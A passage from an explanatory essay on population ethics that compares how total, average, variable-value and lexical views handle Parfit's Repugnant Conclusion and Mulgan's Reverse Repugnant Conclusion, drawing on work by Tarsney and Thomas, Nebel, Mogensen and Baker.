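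If *n* people at welfare level *w* join a background population of *N* people whose average welfare is *b*, the overall average changes by *n*(*w* − *b*)/(*n* + *N*). When *N* is far larger than any group one might add, the denominator is nearly the same for every group, so the ranking of groups depends on *n*(*w* − *b*). This is the critical-level formula with *b* as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and variable-value views both agree with a critical-level view when the background is large enough.

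One of their estimates of the background counts past mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and is at least ten trillion. They illustrate their results with an average background welfare of zero, which they consider plausible if the background consists mainly of wild animals. If the ten billion people of A-minus join this background, the overall average falls to about −0.100. If 1.2 trillion people at −1 join it instead, the average falls to about −0.107. The average view, like the total view, thus implies that adding the slightly bad lives is worse than adding the lives of agony.

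Tarsney and Thomas show that the average view implies a counterpart of Parfit's conclusion, which they call "Repugnant Addition", when the background average is zero. When that average is positive, they derive a counterpart of the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, in which adding enough people with good lives can be worse than adding people with terrible ones. An earlier version of their paper *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) adds that when the average is negative, adding enough people with bad lives can be better than adding any given population with good ones. The average view can therefore have the problem in any row of the table of critical levels, depending on how well off the background population is.

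The simple variable-value formula fares no better. It multiplies average welfare by *n*/(*n* + *k*), which is the same as dividing total welfare by *n* + *k*, so it is equivalent to the average view with *k* extra people at welfare level zero. With *k* at ten billion, the formula adds only ten billion imaginary people to a background of ten trillion, too few to change the ranking.

A defender could choose a variable-value view that stays close to the total view even for enormous populations, but that brings back the total view's own problems. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) test two leading variable-value views using plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population across time. They also require the views to satisfy some very weak instances of the principle that adding good lives does not make the world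 worse. Under these conditions, both views become nearly the same as the total view, with implications that should trouble anyone who rejects the total view only because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

Defenders could reply that average and variable-value views still avoid Parfit's and Mulgan's conclusions, which compare complete worlds. This is true, but it seems strange that the choice between adding ten billion tortured people and adding a vast number of slightly unhappy ones should depend on the welfare of extinct mammals. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that the Repugnant Conclusion does not distinguish between candidate theories, so avoiding it should not be a core goal of population ethics. A total utilitarian could extend this argument to Mulgan's conclusion, though critics might equally infer that all these theories are wrong.

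### Does the mere addition argument work in reverse?

If an argument as good as Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox led from A-minus to Z-minus, even people who reject the total view would be under pressure to accept the reverse conclusion.

Carlson credits Ng with the first explicit statement of the trilemma that grew out of Parfit's paradox. The options are to accept the Repugnant Conclusion or to reject one of the two claims behind Parfit's steps. The first claim is that adding people with good lives, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. The second is that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal population of the same size with lower average welfare. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, says that rejecting the second claim seems to commit one to "an untenable anti-egalitarianism".

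Carlson's second trilemma roughly mirrors this one. Reversing every sign in the first trilemma turns the claim about addition into the Negative Mere Addition Principle, which is even more convincing than the original. According to *An Impossibility Theorem*, Parfit had doubts about adding good lives that were much worse than everyone else's, but few people would doubt that adding miserable lives makes things worse. The claim about equality is much less convincing when reversed. Its exact reversal is that a perfectly equal population is worse than an unequal one of the same size with higher average welfare. Equality could then never make up for even the smallest loss of average welfare, which nobody who values equality would accept.

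The reversed argument stalls at the step that equalizes welfare. Suppose ten billion people at −50 are added to the ten billion in A-minus, which clearly makes things worse and brings the average to −75. Everyone then moves to −76, which lowers the average slightly but removes the inequality. Ten billion people in agony gain 24 points each, while the others lose 26. Many people would call this an improvement, and the same conflict between equality and total welfare blocked the negative version of Huemer's proof.

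Smaller steps can repair the argument. Instead of moving everyone to −76, the first round moves them all to −99. The people who were in agony gain one point each and an equal number of others lose 49, which even a committed egalitarian might consider worse overall. The resulting world has twenty billion people at −99 and is worse than A-minus. Each later round adds people who are less badly off, then moves everyone to a level one point higher than the previous round's. Individual losses are smaller in later rounds, but adding more people can make up for this. After 99 rounds everyone is at −1, and the world is worse than A-minus.

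Giving extra weight to the worst off does not stop this argument as long as the weight is finite, because one can always add enough people for their losses to outweigh the gain to the worst off. An opponent must hold that in some round, a gain of one point for the worst off outweighs losses to any number of people who are less badly off. The most natural choice is the round in which the worst off cease to be in agony, but this requires a point at which one more small improvement ends the agony.

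## What it costs to block both conclusions

Defenders of lexical views accept that there is such a point. They hold that enough lives of one kind outweigh any number of another kind, so ten billion lives of agony can be worse than any number of lives almost worth living. They must therefore give up the assumption behind both conclusions, which is that a single real number can represent how good or bad a life is, so that enough small amounts of welfare exceed any large one. Nebel rejects this assumption about welfare but keeps the principle that a population is better if it contains more welfare.

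### Welfare with two parts

Nebel represents the welfare of each life with a pair of numbers, (*i*, *t*). The first measures how well the life goes in important ways and the second how well it goes in trivial ways. He does not settle what belongs in each part, but virtue, knowledge and friendship might be important and mild sensory pleasures trivial. An excellent life has a positive *i*, and a horrible life has a negative one. Lives barely worth living and lives almost worth living both have an *i* of zero, but *t* is positive for the former and negative for the latter.

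To find a population's total, one adds up the important and trivial parts separately. The simplest way to compare two totals works like alphabetical order. The total with the higher important part is greater, and the trivial parts matter only if the important parts are equal.

Suppose an excellent life has a value of (10, 50) and a life barely worth living has a value of (0, 1), where the first number is the more important one. A contains ten billion excellent lives and totals (100 billion, 500 billion). Z contains a quintillion lives barely worth living and totals (0, 1 quintillion). A is better because its first number is higher, and adding people to Z never raises Z's first number. In the negative case, A-minus contains ten billion lives of agony at (−10, −50) and totals (−100 billion, −500 billion), while Z-minus contains a quintillion lives at (0, −1) and totals (0, −1 quintillion).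 Z-minus is better than A-minus, however many people Z-minus contains.

This works only if the lives in Z and Z-minus are exactly neutral in the important ways. If important goods can come in tiny amounts, enough lives at (0.001, 0) would be better than A, which may be just as repugnant. Nebel replies that some important things may be all or nothing, such as whether a life is meaningful. He also replies that others may require a combination of goods, such as close relationships, understanding and achievement, so that a life with even a little of the combination is already quite good. A hedonist can use these replies only after giving some pleasures or pains priority over others.

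The negative case also depends on what the lives in Z-minus contain. Drab lives can be at (0, −1), but lives whose agonies slightly outweigh their ecstasies might be at (−0.001, 0). More than 100 trillion of the latter would be worse than A-minus, though together they would also contain far more agony than A-minus does.

### Thresholds instead of strict priority

Nebel rejects the alphabetical ordering as too extreme. It implies that one excellent life is better than any number of lives barely worth living, and that one horrible life is worse than any number of lives almost worth living. It also implies that the smallest important gain to a person makes up for any trivial loss. On a more moderate view, ten billion lives of agony are worse than any number of slightly bad lives, but a single life of agony is not.

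Three principles together rule out this moderate view:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next, so if it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z.
- Separability: adding the same people to two populations does not change how they rank.

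Suppose that one life of agony is not worse than a million slightly bad lives. By completeness, it is at least as good. By separability, we can add a second life of agony to both sides, so two lives of agony are at least as good as one life of agony and a million slightly bad lives. We can also add a million slightly bad lives to both sides of the original comparison, so this mixed population is at least as good as two million slightly bad lives. By transitivity, two lives of agony are at least as good as two million slightly bad lives. Repeating the argument shows that ten billion lives of agony are at least as good as ten quadrillion slightly bad lives, which contradicts the moderate view.

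Nebel gives up completeness. He compares populations to the Beatles albums *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*, neither of which seems better than the other. If they were equally good, adding one great song to *Revolver* would make it better than *Rubber Soul*, but the extra song need not make it better. So the albums are incommensurable, and Nebel thinks some populations are too.

His replacement for the alphabetical ordering has two thresholds, Δ for important welfare and δ for trivial welfare. One total is greater than another if its important part is higher by more than Δ, whatever the trivial parts are. If its important part is higher by less than Δ, it is still greater if its trivial part is at least as high, or if the important gain divided by the trivial loss is more than Δ/δ. Otherwise neither total is greater.

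For example, let Δ be 100 and δ be 1,000, and suppose a life of agony is at (−10, 0) and a slightly bad life at (0, −1). One life of agony is worse than 99 slightly bad lives, but incommensurable with 100 or more. Eleven lives of agony are worse than any number of slightly bad lives, because the difference in the important part is 110. Nebel draws similar distinctions about what people ought to do. He thinks either choice may be permissible when one can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or relieve a vast number of minor headaches. But if one could spare the prisoner a whole year of torture, relieving the headaches instead would be wrong.

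Nebel considers risk the most serious problem for lexical views and responds to Huemer's 2010 objection. Huemer's example involves charities, but the problem also arises for Mulgan's worlds. Suppose the only way to avoid a small risk of A-minus is to create many slightly bad lives. If any risk of A-minus justifies creating them, tiny probabilities dominate every decision. If only the certainty of A-minus justifies it, the lexical view never matters in practice. With a cutoff in between, two risks could each be acceptable alone but unacceptable together.

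Nebel applies his thresholds to expected totals. With the numbers above, avoiding a greater than one-in-a-billion risk of A-minus is worth any number of slightly bad lives. If the risk is smaller and the slightly bad lives are numerous enough, either choice is permissible. Nebel admits that this may be too permissive, since it would always allow creating vast numbers of slightly bad lives to avoid a minuscule risk. He replies that tiny probabilities cause trouble for expected value theories in general.

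A larger difficulty is that Nebel's view depends on incommensurability, and he says in a note that he has come to seriously doubt whether it is possible. Without it, anyone who keeps transitivity and separability must go back to saying that a single life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

### Weighing one terrible life against many good ones

Mogensen shows that, together with two further premises, the same three principles lead to a much stronger result. The first premise, the contrary of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. The second is that enough bad lives, however slightly bad, always outweigh any good lives added with them, however good. The argument has five steps.

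1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
2. By completeness, transitivity and separability, a single tortured life is also worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
3. Suppose one adds a trillion blissful lives to an existing population. By the second premise, adding some number of slightly bad lives as well, perhaps a quadrillion, would make the overall change a bad one.
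4. One tortured life is worse than those quadrillion lives. By separability, adding it alongside the blissful lives is worse than adding the quadrillion.
5. By transitivity, adding a trillion blissful lives and one tortured life is worse than adding nobody.

The same reasoning applies to any number of blissful lives, so no number of them can make up for one sufficiently terrible life. Mogensen calls this view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism.

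Some philosophers find support for such a view in Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness does not depend on her suffering, he no longer thinks her misery outweighs that happiness.

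He says the view's greatest drawback is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain some terrible lives. A defender could set the threshold at a level of suffering so severe that nobody may ever reach it. A defender could also argue that some reasons to preserve humanity do not depend on which populations are better.

Mogensen then considers rejecting each premise. He cannot take giving up transitivity seriously, and he thinks giving up separability invites the problem that average and variable-value views have with unaffected people. Giving up completeness is more plausible, but only the second step requires completeness. It still follows from the rest of the argument that ten billion tortured lives outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, so ten billion would be only one in a billion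 billion of them.

Someone who rejects the first premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen says his argument may be a reason to accept it despite its repugnance, and to be a little more lenient towards the total view. A compromise is to say that the tortured lives and the slightly bad lives are incommensurable. But if the other premises hold, ending all sentient life at once would then not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, no matter how many blissful lives that future also contained.

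Rejecting the second premise means holding that some lives are so good that they can justify adding any number of slightly bad ones. Nebel's theory implies this. One life at (10, 0) and a trillion at (0, −1) total (10, −1 trillion), which is greater than (0, 0) on the alphabetical ordering. Mogensen points out that this could matter for judging the actual world. There may be 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. If such animals have lives just below zero, their numbers could make the world bad overall on the second premise. Without that premise, the best human lives could still outweigh them.

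### A sequence of pains

In *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, Baker (2024) attacks Mogensen's first premise. He imagines a sequence of lives that contain nothing but pain. The first is long and agonizing, and the last is one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is the same as the one before it, except that it is either half a second shorter or slightly less painful.

Suppose that at every step in the sequence, enough of the milder lives would be worse than any given number of the more painful ones. By transitivity, enough one-second lives would then be worse than any given number of lives of agony. Anyone who rejects that result must say that the supposition fails for at least one step. Given separability, no number of the milder lives at that step could be worse than even one of the more painful lives.

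Baker argues that this is plausible only if the two lives differ enormously. Ten billion barely bad lives may not be worse than one life of agony, but ten billion lives that fall just short of agony surely would be. A lexical view that gives up completeness can imply that these two populations are incommensurable, but not that the ten billion lives are worse. One might reply that a small difference in intensity can turn terrible pain into agony, a different kind of pain. Baker answers that even if the difference in welfare is then more than small, it is not large enough to outweigh every difference in numbers.

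Blocking Parfit's conclusion requires a similar break between neighbouring good lives, but Baker finds this much easier to accept. Nebel's suggestion about combinations of goods may help explain why. A capacity for love or achievement can disappear at some point as lives get worse, whereas the lives in Baker's sequence differ only in the length and intensity of their pain. Intuitions about the two conclusions also differ. Mogensen reports that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say they cannot see why the negative one is repugnant. These differences are the best case for using a lexical view to avoid Parfit's conclusion while accepting Mulgan's.

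### Blocking one conclusion or both

Baker calls this combination the Rosy View. He compares it with the Somber View, which blocks only Mulgan's conclusion, and Heavy Tails, which blocks both.

| View | Parfit's conclusion | Mulgan's conclusion | Implication for mixed populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosy View | blocks | accepts | Some number of excellent lives outweighs any number of lives of agony |
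| Somber View | accepts | blocks | Some number of lives of agony outweighs any number of excellent lives |
| Heavy Tails | blocks | blocks | Some number of excellent lives outweighs any number of barely bad lives |

The Rosy View implies what Baker calls the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion. Suppose a million excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones, and take any number of lives of agony. Because the Rosy View accepts Mulgan's conclusion, some number of barely bad lives would be worse than those lives of agony. Baker also assumes that enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of barely bad ones. The million excellent lives are better than those barely good lives, so they outweigh the barely bad lives and therefore the lives of agony. A world with a million excellent lives would then be good overall even if it also contained a trillion people in lifelong agony.

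A defender of the Rosy View can deny that barely good lives outweigh barely bad ones. This blocks the argument, but then even one barely bad life would prevent any number of barely good lives from forming a good population. Baker thinks this is poorly motivated, because on the same view each barely good life makes the world better.

Another way to treat the conclusions differently is to apply a variable-value view only to good lives, so that each additional good life adds less value but each additional bad life counts just as much as the last. Baker objects that adding good populations could then make the universe bad. Suppose a planet has a vast number of excellent lives and one barely bad life, and is good overall. If God keeps creating identical planets, the total value of the excellent lives approaches a limit, but the total badness of the barely bad lives grows without limit and eventually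 exceeds it.

It also doesn't help to deny that any life has positive value, as Fehige does. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls views of this kind "minimalist" and notes that they still face the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion if small amounts of badness add up to any large amount.

Baker finds the Somber View's implication more plausible at first, because enough extreme suffering might spoil any world. But history suggests that the future will contain many lives of agony, so the view tends to favour extinction. The view also implies that a population of ten trillion excellent lives and one life of agony would not be good, which Baker finds hard to believe.

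He considers Heavy Tails the most plausible of the three, although it requires the break in the sequence of pains. It also conflicts with Mogensen's second premise, since it implies that enough excellent lives outweigh any number of barely bad ones. In a passage that Baker quotes, Mogensen writes that this may strike people as the "most repugnant of all". On this view, even a population of one excellent life and ten trillion barely bad lives would not be bad. Baker suggests that if lexical views have such drawbacks, the total view's greater simplicity may be a reason to prefer it. But he would not accept that people ought to create vast numbers of barely good lives instead of relieving extreme suffering.

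### The break at zero

The best reply to the sequence argument is that the total view has a similar break. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* describes a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows. Each later life in the sequence adds one more second of pain, until the lives are bad. If every life is good, neutral or bad, at some point one second of pain turns a good life into one that is not good. On the total view, any number of lives like the last good life is better than any number like the life after it.

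Baker replies that this break separates good lives from lives that are not good, and that no amount of something bad could be better than any amount of something good. A lexical view needs a further break between two bad lives, and at least two such breaks if it gives up completeness.

The breaks also differ in how much it matters to cross them. On the total view, a person whose life falls from +0.001 to −0.001 loses very little, and a slight benefit to someone else can make up for the loss. On the alphabetical ordering, no number of slight benefits to others can make up for one person's life falling across the break into agony. Nebel's thresholds reduce this difference, because one person's fall may leave the two outcomes incommensurable, but the difference remains when enough people fall.

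Nebel argues that the lexical break seems absurd only because the boundary of agony or excellence is vague. Few people would deny that excellent lives exist merely because nobody can identify the last one in a gradual sequence. Vagueness can explain why nobody can say where the break is. But according to Thornley, Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz object that a break between two such similar lives is still hard to believe, even if its location is indeterminate.
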